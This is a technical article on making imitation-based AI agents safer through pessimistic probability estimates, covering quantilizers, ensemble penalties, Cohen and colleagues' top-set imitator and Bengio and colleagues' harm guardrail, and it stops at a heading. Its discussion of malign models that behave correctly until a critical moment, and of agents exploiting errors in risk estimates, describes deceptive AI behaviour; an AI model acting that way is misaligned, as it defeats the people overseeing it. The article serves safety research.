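log ℓ(a) = [mean of log p̂_i(a)] − [variance of log p̂_i(a)]

Statisticians use WAIC to correct for the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) used it to flag images unlike those a model was trained on, with five separately trained models in place of the posterior samples that WAIC's formula requires. The paper only needed to rank images, whereas the formula above also turns the score back into a probability. The score's derivation does not ensure that this probability is below p(a).

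Because WAIC squares the spread of the logarithms, it penalizes small disagreements lightly and large ones very heavily. If the members' estimates differ by about 20% from one to the next, the variance term lowers the result by about 3%. If they differ by factors of 100, as they do for X, it lowers the result by a factor of more than a million.

Without the variance term, what remains is the geometric mean:

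ℓ(a) = [p̂_1(a) · p̂_2(a) · … · p̂_N(a)]^(1/N)

The overestimation ratio of this result is the geometric mean of the members' ratios, so it is low enough only if some members underestimate the action by as much as others overestimate it. If one of three members overestimates an action a thousandfold and the other two are exactly right, the geometric mean is still ten times too high. However, a single estimate of zero makes the result zero and rules out the action.

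The minimum asks less of the ensemble:

ℓ(a) = the smallest of p̂_1(a), …, p̂_N(a)

The lowest estimate from any ensemble member is at or below an action's true probability p(a) whenever at least one member does not overestimate it, and that member can differ from action to action. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) makes the same argument about reward models, and warns that being this cautious can reduce performance. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied both the geometric mean and the minimum to imitators of human drivers. A compromise is to average the s lowest estimates, where s is the number of members one is prepared to trust.

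The minimum suits an ensemble of three or five members, but not a full Bayesian posterior. A broad enough set of hypotheses includes, for almost any action, one under which the demonstrator never takes it. The minimum over all of them is then zero nearly everywhere, and the agent can do nothing. A low posterior quantile avoids this:

ℓ(a) = the smallest v for which the posterior probability of p(a) ≤ v is at least δ

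With δ = 0.05, the posterior gives at least a 95% chance that the demonstrator's true probability is ℓ(a) or higher. In economics, *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) studies the same idea as a general theory of choice and shows that judging actions by their worst case and by their best case are the two ends of a family of quantile rules. Using a lower quantile requires the posterior's lower tail to be accurate, but for a rare action the data constrain that part least. Filos and colleagues mention another option, conditional value at risk, which averages over a worst-case share of the posterior instead of using a single quantile.

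### The rules on the three imitators

In the earlier example, the harmful action X (utility 10) had estimates of 0.01, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and the harmless action G (utility 8) had estimates of 0.012, 0.010 and 0.008. Ordinary actions had utility 5. In the table below, the agent takes actions in order of utility until their pessimistic probabilities add up to q = 0.01, then picks among them in proportion to the amounts taken. It doesn't first rescale the pessimistic probabilities to sum to one.

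| Rule | ℓ(X) | ℓ(G) | Share of X | Share of G | Share of ordinary actions | Expected harm | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (no penalty) | 0.0034 | 0.0100 | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 337 | 8.67 |
| Geometric mean | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 | 1% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 10 | 8.01 |
| Minimum, or a quantile with δ up to 1/3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0080 | 0.01% | 80% | 19.99% | 0.1 | 7.40 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0 | 0.0084 | 0% | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0 | 7.51 |
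| WAIC score | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0096 | below 0.000001% | 96% | 4% | 0.000007 | 7.88 |

The agent's limit is still an expected harm of 0.1. The plain mean exceeds it by a factor of 3,367 and the geometric mean by a factor of 100. The other rules stay within it. The minimum meets the limit exactly because imitator 3 happens to be right about X. Subtracting a standard deviation removes X, since a single very high estimate raises the standard deviation more than the mean. WAIC gives X a value about 14,000 times smaller than the lowest imitator's estimate.

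This table alone does not show which penalty is best. If imitator 2 also gave X a probability of 0.01, two of the three members would be badly wrong. The minimum would still be 10⁻⁶, but the mean minus one standard deviation would be about 0.002, and with that penalty the agent would take X 19.5% of the time. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which k = 1 stops working once more than half of the members inflate an action. Raising k to 1.5 would remove X again but also lower the estimate for G.

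Now suppose all three imitators give X a probability of 0.01. The standard deviation is zero, and the mean, geometric mean, minimum and every quantile are 0.01. Every rule selects only X, and expected harm is 1000, the same as with imitator 1 alone. No formula applied to these numbers can detect this shared error, because they would be the same if people really did X one time in a hundred. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant possibilities.

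Sometimes the training data can be divided so that one member is sure to be free of a particular error. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop a model from reciting copyrighted works in its training data. They trained two models on separate halves of the data. A work that appears only once can influence only one of the models, so the other should give it a negligible probability. In their example, each model recites a different memorized work half the time and otherwise behaves like the other model. Taking the minimum of their probabilities removes both works and leaves the common behavior.

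The same division of the data would help when a rare action appeared once in training and the imitator now overestimates its probability, because only one member would have been trained on that example. It would not help with errors in generalizing to a new situation, because members with the same design and similar data may well make the same errors.

### The guarantee that a low estimate restores

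If the pessimistic probabilities really are low enough, the quantilizer's original proof works again with one extra step. Suppose that ℓ(a) ≤ p(a) for every action, and let Z be the sum of ℓ(a) over all actions. Z is at most 1, and 1 − Z is the probability that the penalty has removed. Suppose also that Z ≥ q, so that there is enough left to fill the selection. The agent fills its selection from the top as before, taking only part of the last action if necessary, and picks each action with probability Q(a), the amount taken divided by q. Since the amount taken is never more than ℓ(a),

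Q(a) ≤ ℓ(a)/q ≤ p(a)/q, for every action a

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ℓ(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)h(a)

Here h(a) is again the harm that the utility function misses. The agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, as for a quantilizer that knows p. The estimates must not be too high, but they can be too low by any amount as long as Z stays above q. The argument also doesn't depend on averaging over possible demonstrators, which caused the problem with the posterior mean.

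The guarantee also weakens gradually as ℓ(a) exceeds p(a). If ℓ(a) is at most c times p(a) for every action, the same two lines limit the agent's harm to c/q times the demonstrator's. The geometric mean gives X a probability 100 times too high, so c = 100, and the limit rises from 100 times the demonstrator's harm to 10,000 times. But c has to cover the worst action the agent could select, so it can still be very large for a rule that is accurate on nearly every action.

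It may seem natural to divide each ℓ(a) by Z first, so that the pessimistic probabilities form a proper distribution, and then quantilize that. But this gives back some of the removed probability:

Q(a) ≤ ℓ(a)/(qZ) ≤ p(a)/(qZ)

Normalizing first is the same as using qZ in place of q. For the minimum over the three imitators, Z is 0.986, so the multiplier rises only from 100 to 101.4. Z is this close to 1 largely because the example treats all ordinary actions as one. If they were separate, the imitators might assign them different probabilities even when their totals matched, and Z, the sum of the minimums for each action, would then be much smaller. If Z were 0.05, normalizing would raise the multiplier to 2,000.

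Vyas and colleagues normalize because their model always has to produce some output, and their bound on copying contains the same factor of 1/Z. They show that, for two models, Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between them. When Z is small, the imitators hardly agree on anything, but an agent that normalizes will still act as readily as in any other situation.

Without normalizing, the agent can tell when the total Z is less than q. It then picks each action a with probability ℓ(a)/q and abstains with the remaining probability 1 − Z/q. The harm bound still holds if abstaining is harmless. If the agent instead asks the demonstrator to act, this adds at most the demonstrator's own expected harm.

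### Drawing, accepting and ranking candidates

No agent can list every possible email or plan and add up the probabilities. It can draw candidates and discard some of them at random, using an acceptance step that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, proposed for combining models when some may be unsafe. With a quantilizer's ranking added, the procedure is as follows:

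1. Pick an ensemble member at random and draw an action from it. Over many draws, this amounts to drawing from the ensemble's average, p̄(a).
2. Ask every member for the probability of that action, and compute ℓ(a) from the answers.
3. Accept the action with probability ℓ(a)/p̄(a), and otherwise discard it.
4. After n draws, rank the accepted actions by utility and put the best ones into qn slots, one per slot.
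5. Pick a slot at random. If it holds an action, take that action, and if it is empty, abstain.

A single draw yields an accepted copy of a with probability p̄(a) · ℓ(a)/p̄(a) = ℓ(a), so discarding candidates this way turns draws from the average into draws from the pessimistic probabilities. The number of slots must depend on n, not on how many candidates survive, because keeping the top 1% of the survivors would in effect normalize those probabilities.

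With 10,000 draws and q = 0.01, there are 100 slots. On average, about 34 of the draws are X and 100 are G. Under the minimum rule, the agent accepts each X with probability 10⁻⁶/0.003367, or about 1 in 3,400, and each G with probability 0.8. On average, it accepts 0.01 copies of X and 80 of G, and ordinary actions fill the other 20 or so slots. The chance of taking X is therefore 0.01%, as in the table.

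The guarantee holds for any n that makes qn a whole number, so it doesn't require a large number of draws. On average, n · ℓ(a) of the draws are accepted copies of a, and each fills at most one of the qn slots, so the agent takes a with probability at most ℓ(a)/q. With n = 100 there is only one slot, and the agent takes the best surviving candidate from the 100 draws.

The agent needs each member's probability for every candidate, including candidates that another member proposed. Language models can supply these probabilities, but a person or a closed system can't. The acceptance probability must not exceed 1. Every rule above ensures this except the quantile, which can exceed the mean when a few hypotheses give very low estimates. Accepting with probability 1 then keeps the bound intact, because the agent takes the action less often than ℓ(a) allows. The computation required grows with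 the size of the ensemble and with 1/q, because sampling the demonstrator's rarer actions takes more draws.

### Penalizing the probability or the utility

Many published penalties lower an action's score and leave its probability alone. A quantilizer could do this by keeping p̄(a) as its base distribution and ranking actions by

U(a) − λ · D(a)

where U is utility, D is the ensemble's disagreement about the action's probability, and λ is a weight. Let D be the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, which is 3.76 for X and 0.17 for G, and let λ = 1. The score of X falls from 10 to 6.24, and that of G falls from 8 to 7.83. G now ranks first and fills the entire top 1%, because its mean probability is exactly 0.01. The agent never takes X, and the penalty seems to have worked.

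But if X had a utility of 20, its score would be 16.24, and it would again rank first and fill 33.7% of the selection, as it did with no penalty. A larger λ would keep this X out, but a still higher utility would outweigh the larger λ. An agent that searches widely for high utility is likely to find such actions, particularly if its utility function is flawed. With pessimistic probabilities, the agent takes X at most ℓ(X)/q of the time, even if X's utility is a million. Carey noted a related problem with agents that pick the action with the highest weighted sum of utility and imitation. When the possible actions form a continuum, each action has probability zero under the demonstrations, and the loss from picking just one has no limit.

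Lowering the score also provides a guarantee, which limits lost value but not hidden harm. Let V be the true value of each policy and V̂ an estimate that is never above it. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) shows that the policy with the highest V̂ falls short of the best policy π* by at most V(π*) − V̂(π*), which is how much the estimate underrates π*. This holds because the chosen policy is worth at least its own estimate, which is at least the estimate for π*. The guarantee is useful when V measures everything we care about, but if the utility function omits something, a cautious estimate of utility omits it too.

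Some recent methods build the score itself out of probabilities. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies, compares each one's log-probability for a response with that of a reference model, and uses the lowest result, after an adjustment, as a pessimistic reward. Taking the minimum protects against errors in the learned preferences, not against overestimating how likely a demonstrator is to choose a response. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) penalizes disagreement during training, so the imitator learns to avoid situations in which the members of an ensemble give its actions different probabilities.

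Quantilizing and the KL penalties common in language-model training both control a Rényi divergence between an agent's distribution Q and a base distribution B. The divergence of order α is [1/(α − 1)] · log Σ Q(a) · [Q(a)/B(a)]^(α−1). As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence, the average log ratio. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer keeps at or below 1/q while maximizing utility. The order affects how the agent treats very high scores. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the score, so a high enough score can outweigh almost any rarity. For orders between 1 and infinity, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that the multiplier is a power of the score above some threshold and zero below it. The paper proves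 that limiting a divergence of such an order stops the measured reward from growing without bound, under assumptions about how often extreme rewards occur, whereas a KL limit can fail when those rewards are common enough. Among the penalty rules, Vyas and colleagues use the minimum to control the largest ratio and the geometric mean to control KL divergence. The geometric mean let X through at 100 times its limit because an average log ratio can look acceptable while one ratio is huge. Pessimistic probabilities help at every order, because lowering B(a) can only raise the measured divergence, so a limit on it is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the demonstrator.

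### Plans with many steps

When an action is a long text or a plan, the agent can take the minimum once for the whole sequence or separately at each step. The results can be very different. For a sequence of steps a_1, …, a_T, and with each probability conditional on the steps before it,

Π_t [min over i of p̂_i(a_t)] ≤ min over i of [Π_t p̂_i(a_t)]

The left side is the stepwise version. It can't be larger than the right side, because it uses the lowest estimate at every step, so its product is no higher than any member's product. For example, suppose that one of two imitators gives an estimate 10% lower than the other's at each of 100 steps, and that each imitator is the lower one at 50 of them. They give the whole plan the same probability, so the minimum over whole sequences lowers nothing. The stepwise minimum uses the lower estimate at all 100 steps, which makes it 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1/194,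 of that probability.

This extra strictness catches some errors. If each imitator overestimates a different step tenfold and is right about all the others, every imitator overestimates the whole plan tenfold, and so does the minimum over whole plans. The stepwise minimum is correct, because at each step some imitator has the right probability. But small disagreements compound. If taking the minimum removes 2% of the total probability at each step, only about 13% is left after 100 steps (0.98¹⁰⁰), and most plans end in abstention. The consensus sampler and Filos and colleagues' driving planner score whole outputs, which avoids this loss when imitators disagree about the details but agree about the result.

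Quantilizing each step separately also lets the multipliers compound, even with perfect probabilities. At q = 0.01, a multiplier of 100 after one step can become 10,000 after two. MIRI's announcement mentions Taylor's related result that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But an agent that acts in the world often has to quantilize each step separately, because it must commit to one step before it can observe what the next one requires.

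Abstaining partway through a plan may not be harmless either, since it could leave a car in the middle of a junction. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) avoids both problems with an imitator that does not search for high utility. At every step, it samples each action with the lowest probability that any of the most plausible models of the demonstrator assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose that step, so the plan can continue.

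## What can be proved about a pessimistic imitator?

Pessimistic probabilities restore the quantilizer's guarantee only if ℓ(a) is at or below p(a), the demonstrator's true probability, for every action. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that meets this condition with a known probability. Their proofs allow the demonstrator to act randomly and to change over time, and they don't need an environment that restarts. Earlier theory assumed repeated episodes, which doesn't suit a driving agent that can't replace its car after a crash.

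### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of demonstrator models. Each model gives a probability to every action, given everything that has happened so far, and has a positive prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The imitator's own actions carry no information about the demonstrator, so they leave the weights unchanged. At each step, the imitator does the following:

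1. It ranks the models by posterior weight. The n-th model joins the "top set" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of models 1 to n.
2. For each action, it sets ℓ(a) to the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives.
3. It takes action a with probability ℓ(a). With the leftover probability, θ = 1 − Σ ℓ(a), it asks the demonstrator to choose.

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values make the imitator more cautious. The n-th model can hold at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so the top set never has more than 1/α members. This limit keeps ℓ from being zero nearly everywhere, as a minimum over the full posterior would be.

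Suppose the three imitators from the earlier example start with equal weights and α = 0.01. At first all three are in the top set, so ℓ(X) = 10⁻⁶ for the harmful action X. After 1,000 identical decisions without X, imitator 1 drops out of the top set and ℓ(X) is still 10⁻⁶, whereas the posterior mean at that point was 48 times too high.

### Why the true model stays in the top set

Let w be the prior weight of the model that matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove that

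P(the true model is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

With w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, for example, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 99%.

The proof follows z, which is 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight. If the demonstrator takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies z by p̄(a)/p(a), where p̄(a) is the posterior mean. This factor is the posterior mean's overestimation ratio. Averaged over the demonstrator's own choices, it is

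Σ p(a) · [p̄(a)/p(a)] = Σ p̄(a) ≤ 1

where the sums cover the actions that the demonstrator might take. So z never rises on average. By a standard result, such a quantity has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Since z starts at 1/w, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α/w. Until then, the true model's weight is above α, which is enough for a place in the top set. Bengio and colleagues, who use the same argument, compare z to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If its price had too good a chance of multiplying, people could expect a profit by buying it and waiting.

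The argument works for any rule about when to ask the demonstrator, as long as the rule depends only on the past. It therefore covers a quantilizer that selects from ℓ(a) and occasionally asks the demonstrator.

### Limits on queries and on dangerous events

While the true model is in the top set, no ℓ(a) exceeds p(a), and the total shortfall equals the probability of asking:

Σ [p(a) − ℓ(a)] = 1 − Σ ℓ(a) = θ

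So if the imitator rarely needs to ask, its own choices must closely match the demonstrator's. Cohen and colleagues limit how often it asks with

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Here θ_t is the query probability at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum over all future steps is finite, so θ_t must approach zero, but the queries need not stop. For example, if θ_t were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still make about 2√T queries in T steps. In general, the theorem allows up to s^(1/3) · T^(2/3) expected queries. The cube appears because the imitator learns only from decisions where it asks. The squared disagreement has a finite sum over those decisions, which are only a share θ_t of the total.

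The bound s grows with the cube of 1/α. Since α must be smaller than w, s grows in effect with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving both α and w makes s about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better bound exists.

Their last theorem concerns dangerous events. An action can happen because the imitator picks it or because the demonstrator picks it when asked, so its total probability is

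ℓ(a) + θ · p(a) ≤ (1 + θ) · p(a)

One decision can therefore at most double an action's probability, and the factor approaches 1 as queries become rare. Over many steps, the factors multiply. Let P_d be the probability that some event happens within T steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let P_i be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the true model in the top set. The proof shows that

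P_i · exp(−[s · T²/P_i]^(1/3)) ≤ P_d

If the demonstrator would never cause the event, neither would the imitator. More generally, P_i must approach zero as P_d does, however bad the event is. But the bound is polylogarithmic, so it shrinks only as fast as a power (here the cube) of the logarithm of 1/P_d grows. Replacing an already tiny P_d with its square makes the bound at most about eight times smaller.

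The theorem requires extreme numbers even in an easy case. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true model starts with half the weight, and α = 0.005. Then s is about 10⁹. To guarantee that an event has at most a 1% chance over 1,000 steps, the theorem requires P_d to be below about 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying by the maximum factor of 2 at each step gives the same guarantee with P_d below only about 10⁻³⁰³. In this case, the theorem gives a better result than doubling only after about 300 billion steps.

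Cohen and colleagues explain that the bound is so weak because their limit on queries holds only on average, and a very unlikely event might consist of exactly those histories in which the imitator keeps making queries for much longer than expected. The theorem also assumes fairness, meaning that people and the environment react to an action the same way whoever chose it. A customer who dislikes dealing with software would violate this assumption.

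### A travel agency with half a million models

The imitator does far better in Cohen and colleagues' toy example than these bounds suggest. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent chooses yes or no for four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A demonstrator model therefore consists of 12 such probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

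With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run of 32,768 steps, over 20 runs. No client ever quit. Clients need a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

Cohen and colleagues show the posterior after 1,000 steps of one run. For one recommendation to client 2 (no to the first and third features, yes to the others), the models in the top set give probabilities of 0.111, 0.148, 0.222, 0.296 and 0.444. The leading model, which is almost certainly the true one, gives 0.222, but the imitator uses the minimum, 0.111. That estimate comes from models in which client 2 wants local specialties with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, which has a posterior probability of about one in four million. The minimums for all 16 possible recommendations add up to 0.37, so after about 60 requests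 from client 2, the imitator would still ask the demonstrator 63% of the time.

If the models start with equal weights, the chance that the true one ever leaves the top set is at most 1 in 190 million. The query theorem is no help here, because it allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries in 32,768 steps, and its bound drops below one query per step only after about 10⁵⁰ steps. The example shows that the method can work well even when the theorem guarantees almost nothing. But it is an easy test, because the true model is on the list and the 12 features are independent, which lets a computer update half a million models by tracking a few dozen numbers.

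### A safe limit for an agent with a goal

The travel agency's imitator doesn't try to maximize anything. In the 2024 paper with the silent teacher, Cohen and colleagues use the same pessimistic probabilities to limit an agent π that does. While the true model is in the top set, Theorem 4 of that paper gives, for any limit b,

if KL(π‖ℓ) ≤ b, then KL(π‖p) ≤ b

The result follows because ℓ(a) ≤ p(a) implies that log[π(a)/ℓ(a)] is at least log[π(a)/p(a)] for every action. It also holds for long sequences, because a product of underestimates is an underestimate.

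In the example with three equally weighted imitators, an agent that always does X is 5.7 nats from the posterior mean but 13.8 nats from both ℓ and the demonstrator. A limit of 6 nats would therefore allow this behavior if measured from the posterior mean but forbid it if measured from ℓ. Any finite limit forbids an action that the demonstrator would never take.

This avoids the problem with a Bayesian imitator described in Theorem 1 of the same paper. The "doubles" in the theorem's proof can raise the average probability of a high-scoring policy, but they can't raise the minimum above the true model's estimate.

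The doubles still cause a problem when something unprecedented happens. Any double with enough weight to be in the top set will then predict differently from the true model, so ℓ falls and the agent may have to ask the demonstrator. At worst, ℓ is zero for every action and no policy meets any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act. They suggest giving interrupted sequences a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever its limit allows. They also suggest having it ask the demonstrator instead of stopping when possible. They acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

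### When no model is exactly right

All these results assume realizability, which here means that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many situations. In a forum post presenting the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), first author Michael Cohen argued that imitation at least avoids the difficulty of self-modeling. An agent that models the whole world has to model itself too, whereas an imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models. The imitator's models can therefore include a correct one, but they aren't guaranteed to.

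If a nearly correct model stayed in the top set and its estimates were never more than 10% too high, ℓ would be at most 10% too high at each step, although the errors could still compound over a long plan. The bigger problem is that the model may not stay in the top set, because the argument about z applies only to the exact truth. Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is missing and the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy (another name for KL divergence). That measure depends mostly on common actions.

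Suppose that model A gives X the correct probability of 10⁻⁶ but gives wrong probabilities to ordinary actions, losing 0.02 nats per decision compared with a perfect model. Model B gives X a probability of 0.01 and loses only 0.01 nats per decision. B therefore gains an average of 0.01 nats on A with each demonstration. Even with α = 10⁻¹⁴, model A leaves the top set after about 3,200 demonstrations. From then on ℓ(X) is 0.01, which is 10,000 times too high, so more data make the agent less safe in this example.

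Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause bad events if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely causes them. The example doesn't contradict this, since its best approximation does X one time in a hundred. But it shows that an approximation should count as best only if it is right about rare harmful actions, which fitting the demonstrations doesn't ensure. In the forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, suggested handling cases where the truth is not among the imitator's hypotheses with infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's framework for hypotheses that describe only part of reality. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, was unsure whether this would work.

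### Choosing α when the prior weight is unknown

If α is larger than w, the theorem guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but have no general method for estimating w. Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion, gave an example of what could go wrong. Suppose there are ten billion models with equal weights and α = 10⁻⁴, so the top set has room for only 10,000. If all the models have made the same predictions so far, arbitrary tie-breaking decides which ones get in, and the true model is probably left out. If the models in the top set then all predict the same harmful action, the imitator takes it without querying the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻¹¹, every model gets in, and the true model's different prediction can prevent this.

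In practice, w could be extremely small. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a person would have a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen replied that early data would eliminate most competitors. Of the models that start with more weight than the true one, at least half would probably fail to predict even the paragraph Cohen was writing, so the true model's weight should grow exponentially at first. The paper similarly proposes watching the demonstrator for a while before acting, then treating the resulting posterior as the prior. This works poorly if nearly all the models agree with the true one during that period.

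Christiano's objection, which the copy of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on another site gives in full, is about "malign" models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until some critical moment and then predict a catastrophic action. Suppose there are N models, each with weight w = 1/N, and N decisions to make. Only one model is correct. At one decision, not known in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. One model therefore disagrees with all the others at every decision, and the imitator can't tell when that model is right. To be safe, it has to query the demonstrator at all N decisions, or 1/w times.

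Cohen agreed and said the proven bound is even worse, but thought this situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. The objection is about the demonstrator's time, not the guarantee that the true model stays in the top set. In practice, though, operators who get tired of answering questions may raise α, which affects that guarantee.

Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when there are two possible actions and the models are deterministic. Suppose the malign models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ. The agent discards models with less weight than δ. It acts only if one action leads the other by more than ε or no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it makes a query. While the remaining models' total weight is much more than ε, each query eliminates about half of it. After that, each query eliminates at least one model.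 The agent makes around log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries in total.

Christiano accepted this for demonstrators that don't act randomly, but thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. That depends on whether the shortest malign model is shorter than the shortest honest one, since under a prior based on program length every extra bit doubles the ratio. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a malign one must work out the same predictions and also decide when to depart from them. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can write a longer one and run it. If models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits wouldn't be surprising. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure the difference, and one so small relative to the models' length is hard to judge by intuition.

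In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) give reasons for rejecting six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano about malign hypotheses. Their conclusion is about imitators, but an agent that searches an imitator's possible actions for high utility may bring out behavior that the imitator alone would almost never produce.

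### Replacing the top set with something computable

The imitator is computable if the models are, for example, linear-time programs, but listing and weighing such programs is infeasible in practice. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described finding a tractable approximation as an open question, so they had no experiments on the method.

An ensemble of neural networks is the obvious substitute, but Cohen and colleagues warn that it may not cover enough of the posterior. In the forum discussion, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that ordinary training resembles a search for the single most probable model, and that repeating it tends to produce networks that behave alike. Kosoy thought random starting points or added noise might produce enough variety. When another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, raised the possibility of correlated errors, michaelcohen agreed and claimed to have a solution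 only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Even an ideal ensemble would give a much weaker guarantee than the top set. If its N members are independent draws from a correct posterior, the demonstrator's true probabilities are distributed like one more draw. For an action fixed in advance, the chance that every member overestimates its probability is then at most 1/(N + 1). With five members, that limit is one in six, and lowering it to one in a million would take about a million members. The chance can be higher for an action the agent selects, because the search favors actions that all the members overestimate. The top set avoids this problem because it contains the true model, so its guarantee covers every action at once.

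### Bounding the probability of harm directly

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses the same top set to predict harm instead of the demonstrator's behavior. Here the models are theories of the world, and each one predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δw, where w is now the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

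P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory in the top set

A guardrail can then reject any action for which the right side exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate is never below the correct one.

They also consider using a single cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, this theory eventually predicts at least as much harm as the true one. There is no bound on how long that takes, and the assumption fails for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Without the assumption, they can bound the true risk by the largest such product divided by δw. With δ = 0.01 and w = 10⁻⁶, the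 product is multiplied by 100 million, so the bound will often exceed 1 and not rule out any level of risk.

A guardrail of this kind could approve actions that no demonstrator would think of, provided they are safe under every plausible theory. But it needs data to learn what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that data to future work. A quantilizer doesn't need such data, because its bound covers harms that nobody has identified.

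Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. Each arm's average payout depends on ten known yes-or-no features and on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, which the agent has to infer. All 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely at the start. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior mean, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

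For larger values of α, the inequality held much more often than the theorem promised, mostly because of fairly safe actions. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. As with imitators, good results over all actions hid errors about the few dangerous ones. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities, with a 10% risk limit at each step, still allowed many explosions, since taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one.

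Bengio and colleagues hope to make the method practical by training neural networks to estimate the posterior. They warn that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, and that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimated risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of a trained estimator further and proposes a "Predictor" that learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that the odds of harm would be too much higher with the answer than without it.

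Their theorem takes a different approach to the worry about malign hypotheses. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To be dangerous, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument assumes that such Predictors are rare before training and that training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The paper states what the processing of the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues measure safety relative to the posterior, not to the true state of the world, and exclude harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. One such mistake is the posterior mean overestimating the probability of a rare action 48-fold, as it does after the 1,000 decisions without X.

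## How much overestimation do the penalties remove?

A few trained imitators don't provide a guarantee like the top set's. A penalty based on their estimates mainly removes the part of an overestimate that they don't share. With five imitators, the penalty can remove most of a typical overestimate if their errors are independent, but if their errors are nearly identical, using five is little better than using one.

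### What correlated errors leave behind

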